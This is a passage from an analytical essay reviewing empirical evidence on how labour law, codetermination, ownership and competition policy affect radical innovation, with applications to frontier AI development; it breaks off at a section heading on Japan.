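Some researchers add Iceland to the coordinated group, and several other placements are open to dispute. Boschma and Capone (2015), in *Institutions and Diversification*, cite evidence that Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland moved from the coordinated to the liberal model during the 1990s. Japan protects jobs strongly, but its employees have few legal rights to a say in management, and its training relies more on universities than on apprenticeships. Even Germany, the textbook coordinated economy, liberalized its corporate governance in the 1990s. With only 16 countries in the two main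 groups, reclassifying two or three can change a result.

### The American outlier

Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, tested the theory on far more data, including 2.9 million American patents granted to inventors from many countries between 1963 and 1999, 16 million citations, and counts of scholarly articles. Patents cite earlier related patents, so a patent that many later ones cite has probably had a large influence on its field. Researchers can therefore use citation counts to measure how radical an invention was, without assuming it from the industry.

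Little of this evidence fitted the theory, and the apparent advantage of liberal economies depended heavily on the United States. When the United States was excluded, the theory predicted which fields a country would specialize in only slightly better than chance. Judged by citations, innovation in the remaining liberal economies appeared less radical than in the coordinated ones.

An invented example shows how one country can have this effect:

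| Country | Group | Patents | Citations per patent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Liberal | 1,000 | 10 |
| B | Liberal | 50 | 5 |
| C | Liberal | 50 | 6 |
| D | Coordinated | 300 | 7 |
| E | Coordinated | 200 | 8 |
| F | Coordinated | 100 | 6 |

If we pool the patents in each group, the liberal economies average 9.6 citations per patent and the coordinated ones 7.2. But country A holds 91 percent of the liberal patents, so it largely determines the liberal average. If we count each country equally, both groups average exactly 7. Without A, the liberal average drops to 5.5, below that of the coordinated economies.

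A defender of the theory could object to leaving out the United States, since it is the purest liberal economy as well as the largest, and therefore the most informative case. But if liberal institutions were enough to produce radical innovation, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland should show at least a weaker version of the American pattern. They don't, which suggests that the American advantage comes from something else, or from liberal institutions combined with something the other five lack, such as a very large home market. Taylor's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The same problem arises with frontier AI, where the United States is again the leader.

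American patents also slightly misrepresent other countries' inventions. Inventors tend to apply abroad only when an invention seems worth the cost, so foreign inventions patented in the United States are probably better than average. This may make Germany and Japan look stronger than they are in a comparison with the United States. The problem is smaller when the United States is excluded, because all the remaining patents are foreign. Canadian companies may still file more readily than others because they are so close to the American market.

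### Mixed results from later patent studies

In the most careful follow-up, *Do 'Liberal Market Economies' Really Innovate More Radically than 'Coordinated Market Economies'?*, Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2007) called Hall and Soskice's test "fundamentally flawed" and replaced it with one based on patent citations. They concluded that the theory failed for manufacturing as a whole. In the 2009 journal article of the same title, they still rejected the theory as a general rule, but said that it held for a substantial number of industries and for one important dimension of radicality.

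The article used a broader set of indicators. Besides the number of citations, researchers in this field measure a patent's *generality*, or how widely its influence spreads across fields. If $s_k$ is the share of its citations that come from field $k$, then

$$G = 1 - \sum_k s_k^2$$

A patent whose ten citations all come from one field scores 0, and one whose citations come equally from five fields scores 0.8. *Originality* applies the same formula to the patents that an invention itself cites, since a new idea may combine knowledge from distant areas. Researchers correct both measures for patents with few citations, whose scores are too low because, for example, two citations can't produce a score above 0.5.

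These indicators measure different things. A cancer drug that transformed medicine but had no influence outside it would have many citations but low generality. Liberal institutions could therefore plausibly encourage one form of radical innovation and not others. But testing many industries on several indicators also produces some successes by chance. With 20 industries and three indicators, for example, a false theory would pass about three of 60 tests on average at the usual 5 percent level. The 2009 result supports a narrower theory about particular industries, which would ideally be tested on new data.

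Meelen and colleagues think that earlier tests disagreed partly because researchers used "specialization" to mean three things. A country can specialize in exporting certain goods, in patenting in certain industries, or in making radical rather than incremental inventions within an industry. They found that the theory explains exports rather poorly, accounts for the industries in which countries apply for patents, and can hardly explain how radical their inventions are, as measured by patent citations.

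Liberal institutions may well draw inventors toward fields such as biotechnology and computing, but there is much less evidence that they make inventions in a given field more radical. The weak result for exports is unsurprising, because a company can do its research in one country and manufacture in another.

### How trade patterns changed

Unlike patent data, trade data cover all goods, including those that companies rarely patent, and show whether a country turned its inventions into something that foreigners wanted to buy. Boschma and Capone used trade data to follow 23 rich countries from the 1970s to 2010. They divided products into those that liberal economies should specialize in according to the theory, those that coordinated economies should specialize in, and the rest.

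In the 1970s and 1980s, countries that specialized in one group of products tended not to specialize in the other, and most specialized in the group predicted for their type of economy. Denmark, Iceland and the Netherlands were exceptions among the coordinated economies, and Britain among the liberal ones. The United States was the only country to specialize in both groups.

However, the list of "liberal" products oddly groups agriculture and food with electronics, aerospace and biotechnology. Farming is probably part of the reason Australia and New Zealand appear to fit the theory, and it may be part of the reason Denmark and the Netherlands don't. Some of the theory's successes and failures could therefore result from this classification and have little to do with radical innovation.

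From the 1990s the pattern faded, as both liberal and coordinated economies moved toward specializing in both kinds of product. Institutional reform can't fully explain this, because a coordinated economy that became more liberal should have replaced its old specialization instead of adding a second. France and Ireland also made this shift, although they had reformed relatively little.

Boschma and Capone then asked whether institutions affect how different a country's new industries can be from its existing ones. They treated two products as related if countries that export one successfully tend to export the other successfully too. Suppose 40 countries successfully export cameras, 30 successfully export microscopes, and 24 do both. Then 60 percent of the camera exporters also export microscopes, and 80 percent of the microscope exporters also export cameras. The relatedness score is the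 lower figure, 0.6. From these scores, they calculated how close each product was to what a country already exported successfully, and tested whether closeness predicted success in that product five years later.

Boschma and Capone found that countries in all kinds of economy were more likely to succeed in new industries related to the ones they already had. The effect was stronger where labor relations, corporate governance, product markets and relations between companies relied on coordination outside the market. Countries with more liberal institutions were more likely to succeed in unrelated industries. These differences were clear only when Boschma and Capone measured the institutions separately. When they grouped countries as liberal, coordinated or mixed, the differences had the expected direction but were far from statistically significant.

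This is probably the best cross-country evidence that lightly constrained markets help a society enter new fields. Whether it explains AI is less clear. The United States already had leading software, chip-design and internet companies, so frontier AI was fairly close to what it already did. That relatedness alone would have predicted an American advantage, whatever the country's labor law. AI was further from Germany's strengths in cars and machinery, and coordinated economies seem to have more trouble entering fields far from their existing ones.

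### Why mixed economies did well

Hall and Soskice expected countries to do best when their institutions all followed the same logic. A comparison of trade in 14 manufacturing industries across 22 rich countries from 1995 to 2003 suggests the opposite, based on 2,772 annual observations.

The researchers measured success by an industry's contribution to the trade balance. If $X_i$ and $M_i$ are the industry's exports and imports, and $X$ and $M$ are the country's totals, this is

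$$(X_i - M_i) - (X - M)\,\frac{X_i + M_i}{X + M}$$

An industry's contribution to the trade balance is its actual balance minus the balance it would have if the country's overall surplus or deficit were spread across industries in proportion to their trade. Suppose a country exports 100 and imports 120, and its machinery industry exports 30 and imports 25. Machinery accounts for a quarter of all trade, so its proportional share of the deficit of 20 would be 5. It has a surplus of 5 instead, so its contribution is 10, or about 4.5 percent of total trade. Counting imports matters because a country that only assembles foreign components can export a lot without being especially good at the industry.

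An ordinary regression estimates the separate effect of each institution, but the theory is about combinations of institutions. The researchers therefore used fuzzy-set comparison, which gives each case a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a category such as "coordinated employment relations." A case's score for a combination of categories is the lowest of its scores for the individual categories. Five areas of institutions, plus whether an industry's patents were unusually radical, give 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations.

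The next step is to check whether cases that belong to a combination also succeed. Suppose four industries score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for a combination, and 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 for trade success. Adding up the lower score from each pair gives an overlap of 1.9. Dividing this by the total score for the combination, 2.1, gives a *consistency* of 0.90, so belonging to the combination nearly always goes with success. Dividing the overlap by the total score for success, 2.8, gives a *coverage* of 0.68, because the fourth industry succeeded in some other way. The researchers required a consistency clearly above 0.80 and at least 40 cases.

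Three combinations passed, and together they covered about 48 percent of trade success:

- Fully coordinated economies succeeded in industries with incremental innovation. Austria was the main example.
- Mostly liberal economies with coordinated employment relations succeeded in industries with radical innovation. The examples were Japan, Ireland and, in the late 1990s, Switzerland.
- Mostly coordinated economies with liberal corporate governance also succeeded in industries with radical innovation. This described Germany, particularly in cars, chemicals, drugs and machinery.

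Fully liberal economies showed no advantage in radical industries. They also tended to do badly in incremental ones.

The two combinations that succeeded in radical industries both had liberal corporate governance and coordinated employment relations, meaning coordinated wage bargaining and either long job tenure or strong protection from dismissal. This contradicts the idea that workers' bargaining power must keep a country out of radical industries. The researchers argue that each institution limits the other's weaknesses. Companies need experienced staff to turn a new technology into a product, and a fluid labor market makes it hard to keep them. Pressure from shareholders makes it harder for managers and secure employees to resist change.

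The results are less favorable to concentrated ownership. The study counted a country's corporate governance as coordinated if most large companies had a shareholder with at least 10 percent and either the stock market was small or shareholders had weak legal rights. Neither of the combinations that succeeded in radical industries included coordinated governance. Greece and Portugal had it and did badly in those industries. Both countries also mixed liberal and coordinated institutions, so mixing them was evidently not enough.

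These findings rest on less evidence than the number of observations suggests. Institutions change slowly, so nine years of data on 14 German industries mostly describe one set of institutions. One of the two successful combinations for radical industries is based essentially on Germany alone, and the other on three countries. When the researchers used a more common trade index that ignores imports, only the German combination passed. With a broader definition of radical patents, both mixed combinations passed but the fully coordinated one did not.

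The failure to find a liberal advantage is also limited evidence about AI, because the study's data tend to understate American strengths. The study covered only manufacturing, which leaves out software and online services. It also used trade statistics, which record where companies make goods, not where they design them. If American engineers design a phone and workers in Asia assemble it, the phone counts as an American import.

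Trade patterns may have causes outside the five areas of institutions. Anzolin and Benassi emphasize industrial policy, through which governments can build new technological capabilities or use existing ones to create new industries. *The Comparative Political Economy of the Green Transition* (Cigna 2025) examines how training systems shape which parts of the green economy European countries specialize in. If policy can change what a country is good at, its past specialization is weaker evidence of what its institutions would allow in the future.

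### Federal states and democracies

The studies so far concern markets, labor and companies, and fewer have tested the effect of decentralized political authority. In *Political Decentralization and Technological Innovation* (2007), Taylor found little evidence of a general relationship between decentralization and innovation, using patents, scientific publications and high-technology exports. He was testing the common belief that federal and other decentralized states are more innovative because their regions compete and experiment. His finding is consistent with the fact that innovative countries include both federal states, such as the United States, Germany and Switzerland, and non-federal ones, such as Japan, Sweden and Finland.

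The result weakens Soskice's argument that several of the United States' strengths came from its weak federal government in the nineteenth century. The argument may be right about the United States, but if dispersed authority had the same effect everywhere, other federal states should have benefited too.

*Does Democracy Cause Innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) covers 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. Democracies produce many more patents than autocracies, but they are also richer and better educated, which could explain the difference. Gao and colleagues therefore compared how patenting changed in countries that became democratic with how it changed over the same period in countries that did not. They found no direct positive effect of democracy on the number of patents, their citations or their originality.

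This finding supports neither the view that democracy makes a society inventive nor the opposite view. It is also limited as evidence about the technological frontier, because most countries that became democratic in those decades were far from it. South Korea and Taiwan are unusual in having reached it in some industries. We can learn little from such a study about what would happen if an advanced democracy gave its citizens more control over technology.

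### What patents miss

Companies apply for a patent when they expect the legal right to be worth more than secrecy, and how often they expect this varies greatly between industries. Drug companies patent heavily because a rival could otherwise copy a finished molecule. Even in this industry, the number of patents may be a poor guide to innovation. Dosi, Marengo and colleagues (2021) conclude from long-run American evidence in *Big pharma and monopoly capitalism* that drug patents can hardly be seen as a reward for innovation, and describe them as legal barriers.

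Software has the opposite problem. European patent law excludes computer programs as such, and a company that runs a program on its own servers can often keep the important parts secret. An AI developer can protect its training data, methods and finished parameters this way. Much of the skill in training a large model is knowing which of many small choices work well together, so there may be no single invention to patent.

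Patents take years to accumulate citations from later inventors, so the 22-country comparison leaves out the last two years of its patent records, which run to 2005. A citation study of the AI models of 2026 would likewise have to wait until about the end of the decade.

Averages can also hide differences among the most important inventions. In the 22-country comparison, a patent counted as radical if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its industry and year. In an industry with 10,000 patents in a given year, 500 would count as radical, and a patent that started a new industry would count no more than the other 499. A country could therefore have an ordinary share of highly cited patents and still produce the few inventions that advance the frontier.

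Most of these studies also measure what a country is *relatively* good at, which is different from how capable it is. The specialization index has a property that makes this clear. If $s_i$ is class $i$'s share of a country's patents and $w_i$ is its share of the world's, then the average index, weighted by the size of each class, is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{s_i}{w_i} = \sum_i s_i = 1$$

Every country has the same average score, so no country can score above 1 in every field, or below 1 in all of them, however inventive or backward it is. Similarly, a country's contributions to the trade balance add up to zero across all its industries.

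Suppose 5 percent of the world's patents are in AI. A large country with 1,000 AI patents out of 10,000 has a specialization index of 2, while a small country with 100 out of 500 has an index of 4. The small country is twice as specialized but has a tenth as many AI patents. This index suits Hall and Soskice's theory, which is about specialization. The claim that decentralized societies fall behind is about the technological level they reach, so Taylor's citation averages and Gao and colleagues' patent counts are more relevant to it. Neither shows that spreading power holds a country back. Absolute size matters even more in frontier AI because of its high fixed costs.

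## Studies of firms under different ownership and labour rules

Two German companies founded a month apart are far more alike than Germany and the United States. If the law treats such companies differently only because of their founding dates, any systematic difference that later appears between them is probably due to the law.

Most of the better studies subtract one change from another. Suppose companies in one American state filed 10 patents a year each before a court ruling and 13 after it, while companies in a state without such a ruling went from 9 to 11. The estimated effect of the ruling is

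$$(13-10)-(11-9)=1$$

or one extra patent a year. The subtraction removes anything that affected both states, such as a boom in electronics. It gives the wrong answer if the two groups would have drifted apart anyway, so researchers check whether they moved in parallel before the change. As Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2012) point out in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, comparing countries is harder because each country also changes over time in ways that researchers can't observe.

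Comparing firms that have an institution with firms that don't isn't enough to show the institution's effect. Norwegians who work for companies with employee directors earn more and have steadier earnings. But Blandhol and colleagues found that these companies also tend to be larger and more unionized, and that the directors make little if any difference to workers' earnings once size and unionization are taken into account.

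### Employees on the board

Codetermination gives employees a legal right to seats on company boards, or to a say through works councils. In Germany they elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses executives and often must approve large investments. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with this power would consume the company's assets and that investors would then stay away.

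The argument depends on what happens after the owner has paid for a machine. Suppose the machine costs $c$ and the owner could resell it for $c'$. If workers can bargain for a share $\varphi$ of the surplus it produces, the owner will buy machines only as long as the last one yields at least

$$c+\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\,(c-c')$$

If an investment costs 100 and has a resale value of 40, it must yield about 107 for the owner to break even when workers capture a tenth of the surplus over resale value, and about 126 when they capture three-tenths. In the second case, owners don't make worthwhile investments that would yield 110 or 120. Economists call this *hold-up*. It affects only money the owner can't recover, so it should be a serious problem for an AI developer, which could resell its chips but not the electricity and computing time spent on a failed training run.

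A German reform made it possible to test the prediction. Nearly all stock corporations, however small, had to reserve a third of their supervisory board seats for workers. The government wanted to abolish this rule for corporations with 500 employees or fewer, and the opposition wanted to keep it. They compromised by abolishing it only for such companies incorporated on or after August 10, 1994. Older companies could not escape the rule by incorporating again, and the compromise came too late for founders to plan around it.

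*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares companies incorporated within two years on either side of the cutoff. It also uses limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed, as a comparison group. Between 2006 and 2014, the companies with worker directors had roughly 55 to 80 percent more fixed assets per employee (0.44 to 0.59 log points). The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from about zero to nearly a tripling. This is good evidence against a large fall in investment but much weaker evidence for a rise.

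The companies with worker directors did not pay measurably more than those without, and the main comparisons rule out a wage effect above about 4 percent. Jäger and colleagues also estimated how much of a rise in productivity goes to workers. In companies without worker directors, pay was about 0.7 percent higher where value added per worker was 10 percent higher, and the relationship was nearly the same in companies with them. The board seats therefore don't seem to have raised $\varphi$ in the formula, which would explain why owners did not cut back.

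The fixed assets in the previous study include patents, but capital is not the same as innovation. *Co-determination and Innovation* (Kraft, Stank and Dewenter, 2009) tested directly whether a 1976 German law affected patenting. The law raised the workers' share of board seats from a third to a half in companies with more than 2,000 employees, but let the chair, normally a shareholder representative, break ties. The study compared patents granted to 148 firms in 1971–76 and 1981–90, including firms that the law did not cover, and found no sign that the law slowed innovation. This is the most relevant German result, but the sample is small, and patenting at large and smaller firms may have followed different trends even without the law.

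Reforms elsewhere give similar results. In 1991, Finland introduced worker representation in companies with at least 150 employees. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) finds that investment and firm survival did not suffer and labor productivity rose. France is a harder test because its unions and employers are more hostile to each other. A 2015 law requires private companies there with at least 1,000 employees to give workers one or two board seats. An older rule that made mass layoffs more expensive already applied from the same size, so *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) compares how firms on either side of the threshold changed after 2015. Firms above the threshold lost fewer employees, used fewer temporary contracts, and did not perform worse.

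Companies also don't seem to keep their workforces just below the thresholds for worker directors, as they probably would if worker directors were very costly. The Dutch company Bird left the Netherlands after a dispute about a works council, but this is a single case, and works councils, unlike worker directors, have a say in daily matters such as working hours.

One reason for the small effects is that shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers. Jäger and Schoefer suggest two others: many European companies already consult their staff informally, and other institutions, such as industry-wide wage bargaining, may already deal with the problems codetermination is meant to solve. They still consider its effect on innovation an open question. So these studies support the view that firms can invest heavily when employees have a minority voice, but we can't infer from them what would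 happen if employees had a majority.

### Protection from dismissal

Employers can also hold up inventors by withholding their reward after they succeed, and inventors who expect this have less reason to try. In 2010 two video-game developers sued Activision, claiming that it had fired them weeks before they were due royalties on a game with more than $1 billion in sales. Activision countersued, accusing them of holding the game hostage.

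Acharya and colleagues use a simple model of this. An inventor who makes effort $e$ succeeds with probability $e$ and bears a personal cost of $e^2/2$. If success adds $G$ to the project's value and she expects to keep a share $s$ of it, she chooses $e=sG$. When $G=0.8$ and she expects to keep half, she succeeds 40 percent of the time. If legal protection raises her expected share to 60 percent, she succeeds 48 percent of the time.

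American employers have traditionally been free to dismiss people for any reason. State courts began introducing exceptions in the 1970s, and by 1999 courts in 13 states had adopted the most far-reaching one, which penalizes employers who dismiss someone in bad faith. In California between 1980 and 1986, plaintiffs in wrongful-dismissal trials won 68 percent of the time and received $650,000 on average, about 18 times their average annual salary.

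Acharya and colleagues compared 5,698 American firms from 1971 to 1999 in states that did and did not adopt an exception. After courts adopted the good-faith exception, firms produced 12.2 percent more patents, and their patents received 18.8 percent more citations. The effect began about two years after the ruling and appeared only in industries that innovate heavily. Start-ups also opened 12.4 percent more establishments. The patent results barely changed when the study excluded California and Massachusetts, which accounted for about a fifth of American patents.

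These results contradict the idea that protecting employees must reduce innovation. But the good-faith exception makes it risky to cheat an inventor while leaving a company fairly free to close a division after an honest failure, whereas European rules on mass layoffs make closing a division expensive whatever the motive. *Labor Laws and Innovation* (2010), by the same three researchers, examined changes in national dismissal laws and found that stricter laws went with more innovation, particularly in innovation-intensive sectors. That evidence is closer to the European case, but it has the usual weaknesses of cross-country comparisons.

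Keum's *Penalizing the Underdogs* examined which companies the same kind of American rulings affected. A company that falls behind its industry has less to lose from trying something new, and Keum found that such companies normally file 3.5 percent more patents. The rulings eliminated this increase. Their effect was strongest where an employer's conduct had implied that it would dismiss people only for good reason. The decline was concentrated in radical technologies and the most-cited patents. Lagging companies dismissed fewer inventors and hired fewer from outside. In slow-moving industries, however, the rulings increased innovation.

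Both studies could be right, because Acharya and colleagues estimated an average over all firms, while Keum looked at the firms that most needed to change. Protection from dismissal may encourage inventors in a successful company but make it harder for a struggling one to replace its inventors with people who know a different technology. That is a bad sign for a country that is behind in AI and trying to reach the frontier, although an effect of 3.5 percent is small. Other forms of worker power may have different effects from dismissal laws. Keum cites a 2015 study by Bradley, Kim and Tian that found companies innovated less after unionization.

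Multinational companies provide another test because they can choose where to put each project. *Employment protection legislation, multinational firms and innovation* (Griffith and Macartney, 2010) found that multinationals put more innovative activity in countries with strong employment protection, but more technologically advanced innovation in countries with weak protection.

Griffith and Macartney's finding supports Hall and Soskice's theory about the kind of innovation a country attracts, but not the broader claim that countries with strong job protection innovate less. It also concerns where companies locate their work, so a strict employment law could shift a radical project from Germany to Boston without reducing innovation worldwide.

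### The European argument about the cost of failure

Coatanlem and Coste made the most influential recent case against dismissal laws, estimating what large companies pay to lay people off. In *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (2024), they put restructuring costs in countries with strong protection at about 10 times the American level. In their larger 2025 sample, the German figure is about 4.4 times the American one. The estimated gap is still large, but it shrank substantially as the data improved.

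They conclude that high layoff costs and frequent failure make investment in technology and biotechnology "essentially unprofitable" in the European Union. In November 2025, Pascal Lamy cited the research and its claim that employment protection is a "first order determinant" of disruptive innovation, Science|Business reported. Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, had earlier chaired the panel that advised the European Commission on Horizon Europe, its current research program.

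Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* applies figures on layoffs to venture capital. They imply that a risky investment should earn about four percentage points less a year in Europe than in the United States, which is close to the five-point gap in returns between European and American venture funds.

The match between the two numbers is less convincing than it looks. Coatanlem and Coste's data come from restructurings at large companies, while venture funds mostly invest in small ones. If a startup fails completely, its investors lose their stake but don't have to pay its employees' severance. Layoff costs could still lower venture returns indirectly, for example if large European companies pay less for startups because reorganizing them afterwards would be hard. But the effect on startups could then be much smaller than four points.

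Coatanlem and Coste combine an accounting calculation with a correlation across about a dozen countries. They, too, have no equivalent of the German cutoff date, and they don't compare the same companies before and after a change in layoff costs. Their calculation still helps show which projects would suffer most. Even in the United States, layoffs can be the largest expense when a company restructures. Works in Progress reports that Google spent $2.1 billion laying off 12,000 people in 2023, more than it spent on breaking office leases. That is about $175,000 a person, or seven months' pay at a salary of $300,000.

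Keum's results and those of Griffith and Macartney make it plausible that expensive layoffs hold back radical projects. But neither study comes close to showing that layoff costs explain most of the gap between Europe and the United States.

### Shareholders and founders

If concentrated ownership helps innovation, a company should become less inventive when it sells shares to the public. Comparing listed and private companies won't show whether this happens, because companies may choose to list just after a breakthrough and would then have less success even if they had stayed private.

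*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein 2015) gets around the problem by comparing companies that listed with similar companies that applied to list but withdrew. Some companies withdraw if the stock market falls between their application and the sale of their shares. A fall in the NASDAQ index has little to do with how inventive a particular company is, so it affects which companies list almost by chance. The study covered thousands of technology companies that listed or withdrew between 1985 and 2003 (Stanford Graduate School of Business 2013).

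The quality of the companies' own inventions, measured by patents, fell after they listed on the stock market. Third Way's *Innovator's Dilemma* puts the decline at 40 percent over five years. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. But listed companies also attracted new people and bought technology from outside. Google had bought about 100 companies by early 2013, and a year later it bought DeepMind.

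This is the best evidence here that spreading ownership reduces innovation within a firm. It's less clear that society loses innovation, because the departing inventors may start new companies and the listed companies may buy inventions that would otherwise have found no buyer. Dispersed ownership may also not be the only cause, since listing lets early employees sell their shares and exposes managers to pressure over quarterly results.

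Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, found more innovation in companies where institutions owned more of the shares. They considered two explanations. Institutional investors might force lazy managers to work, or they might protect managers from being fired when a risky project fails. If the first explanation were right, institutional ownership should matter least where competition already pushes managers to work hard. Instead, it mattered more in competitive industries, and chief executives with more institutional shareholders were less likely to lose their jobs after profits fell.

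Institutional investors include pension funds, so many people can share a company's profits while a few professional investors understand the company well enough to tolerate a bad year. This gives some support to the idea that pension money could finance risky technology, though an association between institutional ownership and innovation is weaker evidence than Bernstein's comparison.

Founders can get similar protection from dual-class shares. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* reports that about 10 percent of American companies listing in 2000 had unequal voting rights, compared with about 35 percent in 2025, and that the recent increase came mostly from founder-led, venture-backed technology companies.

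*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2026) covers the longest period, 52 years of data on American companies. It follows companies that introduced a second class of shares with unequal votes and companies that switched to equal votes for all shares. After a company introduced dual-class shares, its market value rose at first and then declined, but its innovative output increased and stayed higher. The effects were concentrated in industries where founders must make investments that are valuable only inside their own company. A founder who could lose control has less reason to spend years on such an investment.

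The study also reports drawbacks. As dual-class companies age, their investment responds less to new opportunities, and investors pay a growing premium for shares with more votes, which suggests that control brings private benefits. In an earlier version, Kim and Michaely used data from 1971 to 2015 and concluded that mature dual-class companies became less efficient at innovation. Both results can be true, because a company can produce more inventions while getting fewer for each dollar it spends, but the change of emphasis is a reason for caution about the long-run effect.

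Two other studies find benefits from dual-class shares. Cao, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *The innovation effect of dual-class shares*, examined 362 dual-class firms between 1976 and 2006 and found a significant effect in high-technology sectors and in companies at risk of takeover. Lel, Netter and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, studied regulatory changes, which companies don't choose, and found that banning dual-class shares lowered research output in the long run. In most of this literature, however, companies decide when to change their shares. A founder who expects a burst of inventions may want to secure control beforehand, and researchers may then attribute to that control inventions that would have happened anyway.

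The ownership studies therefore suggest that risky projects need someone to protect them from impatient shareholders. A founder with extra votes can do this, and apparently so can a well-informed institution. This supports concentrated control more than concentrated wealth, because dual-class shares let founders keep control while others own most of the equity.

### Competition and Bell's patents

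In a 2005 study of British companies, Aghion and four co-authors found an inverted U, in which innovation is highest at intermediate levels of competition and lower when competition is weak or fierce. Acharya and colleagues rely on this result when they control for competition.

The effect of competition on innovation depends on how far apart rivals are. Suppose a company earns 10 if it is ahead of its rival, 4 if they are level, and nothing if it is behind. A level company then gains 6 by pulling ahead, and a company that is behind gains 4 by catching up. If fiercer competition cuts the profit of level rivals to 1, pulling ahead gains 9 but catching up gains only 1. Fiercer competition therefore encourages innovation by companies that are close to their rivals and discourages it by those that have fallen behind. When competition is very fierce, more companies stop trying to catch up, and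 innovation in the industry declines.

If the leading AI developers are closely matched, competition should push them to improve, but it may also discourage new firms, which would have to spend billions to enter a market with thin profits. The inverted U is not a reliable rule, however. In some theories the leader invests more than its challengers to keep them out, and Keum quotes a review that found "seemingly endless variations" in the relationship between competition and innovation.

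The 1956 antitrust settlement with Bell, the American telephone monopoly, provides a clearer test of one remedy for market power. The government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. The settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents for free, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents owned by others.

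In the 2017 version of the study, innovation building on Bell's patents increased by 17 percent, which Watzinger and colleagues attribute mainly to young and small companies. But the increase lasted only outside telecommunications, likely because Bell still controlled the telephone network and therefore the customers for telephone equipment. Newcomers could freely use Bell's technology to make other electronic products, but those that made telephone equipment still had trouble selling it.

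This is consistent with Stiglitz's praise for the telephone monopoly's research and Frey's case for antitrust enforcement. It also shows that a government increased innovation by weakening a powerful company's property rights, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only lightly constrained owners advance technology. However, the study covers only what others built on Bell's existing patents. It can't measure whether a company that expected to have to give away its future patents would do less research or keep more of it secret.

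### From ordinary firms to AI developers

Of the institutions studied, rules that make mass layoffs expensive are the most likely to slow radical projects, because they raise the cost of replacing workers whose skills no longer fit. Rules against bad-faith dismissal seem to help on average, and giving employees a minority of board seats does not visibly reduce investment. The evidence on ownership suggests that patient owners help, and there is some support for founder control. It is uncertain how much of this applies to a company that trains frontier models.

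Layoff costs depend on the number of employees, while frontier AI is unusually capital-intensive. Suppose a carmaker employs 10,000 people at $80,000 a year and buys $2 billion of machinery, while an AI developer employs 1,000 people at $400,000 a year and spends $10 billion on compute. If both projects fail, the difference of 24 months' pay between German and American layoff costs adds $1.6 billion to the carmaker's loss, or 80 percent of its spending on machinery. It adds $0.8 billion to the AI developer's loss, or 8 percent of its spending on compute. Employment protection could therefore explain a good deal of Europe's difficulty with large industrial projects, but much less of its difficulty with frontier models.

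Restrictions on dismissal would matter more for a company shifting from an existing business into AI than for a new AI developer, which has no old workforce to dismiss. A European software company with 50,000 employees might have to lay off thousands to pay for an AI research group. The lagging firms in Keum's study were in roughly that position.

Delay is a more plausible problem with codetermination than hold-up. Hold-up is a serious worry in principle because so much of the spending on a training run cannot be recovered. But leading AI researchers are already scarce enough to bargain hard by threatening to leave, so board seats might add little to their power. If a supervisory board took two extra months to approve each training run, the delay would hardly show in annual data on capital. But in a field where the frontier doubles every year, a company two months late is about 11 percent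 below the level it would otherwise have reached.

The German sample also consists mostly of small companies. Fewer than 7 percent of the stock corporations founded after the cutoff ever had 500 employees. The French companies are larger, but only one or two of their directors represent workers. Neither sample consists of companies that repeatedly make risky investments of billions of dollars.

Another difficulty is that these studies estimate average effects, while a few exceptional firms set the frontier. If a dismissal law raised patenting by 12 percent in nearly all of the 5,698 firms that Acharya and colleagues studied, but stopped one of them from becoming the next Google, their estimate would hardly change. The evidence in favor of founder control has the same problem, since a rule that helps the average dual-class company might also protect a founder who makes a disastrous decision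 at the company that matters most.

Some effects could also shrink if a whole country adopted the rule. When one state protects its inventors better, it may attract talented people from its neighbors, and researchers comparing the states would count their work as extra innovation. A national law could attract people only from abroad. Jäger and Schoefer studied the economy-wide effects of ten major codetermination reforms in Europe between 1960 and 2019. They found no significant effect on productivity growth, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss.

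The Bell settlement is only a partial precedent for AI, because AI developers usually keep their most valuable knowledge secret. A patent describes an invention publicly, so Bell's competitors needed only a free license to use its inventions. An equivalent rule for AI would have to make developers reveal their parameters or methods, and competitors would still need enough compute to build on them.

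## Historical cases and counterexamples

Historical cases are often about the exceptional companies that set the frontier. Each case can test one step in the argument by showing what happened where a supposed ingredient of success was missing. Cases rarely establish the cause, because most successes and failures have several plausible explanations.

### Soviet computing

From the early 1960s the Soviet Union concentrated its microelectronics research in Zelenograd, a planned city near Moscow. Frey contrasts this centrally controlled research with Silicon Valley, where many firms tried different approaches. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided that its main family of computers would copy IBM's System/360. This gave Soviet factories a proven design but committed them to following IBM.

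Soviet power was highly concentrated. One party held political authority, the state owned the factories, and workers could not form independent unions. The failure therefore counts against central control, not against spreading power. It may also count against state ownership, but the Soviet Union combined this with central planning, so we can't separate their effects. Western governments also restricted sales of computers and chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet economy was much poorer than the American one.

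A comparison within the United States avoids most of these complications. Silicon Valley outperformed Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which Frey describes as more hierarchical. Companies in both districts had private owners and operated under the same federal laws. But California courts refused to enforce most noncompete clauses, while Massachusetts courts generally enforced them, so engineers in California could more easily leave for a rival. California's rule, which gives employees bargaining power, probably helped Silicon Valley.

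### Japan and the shift to software

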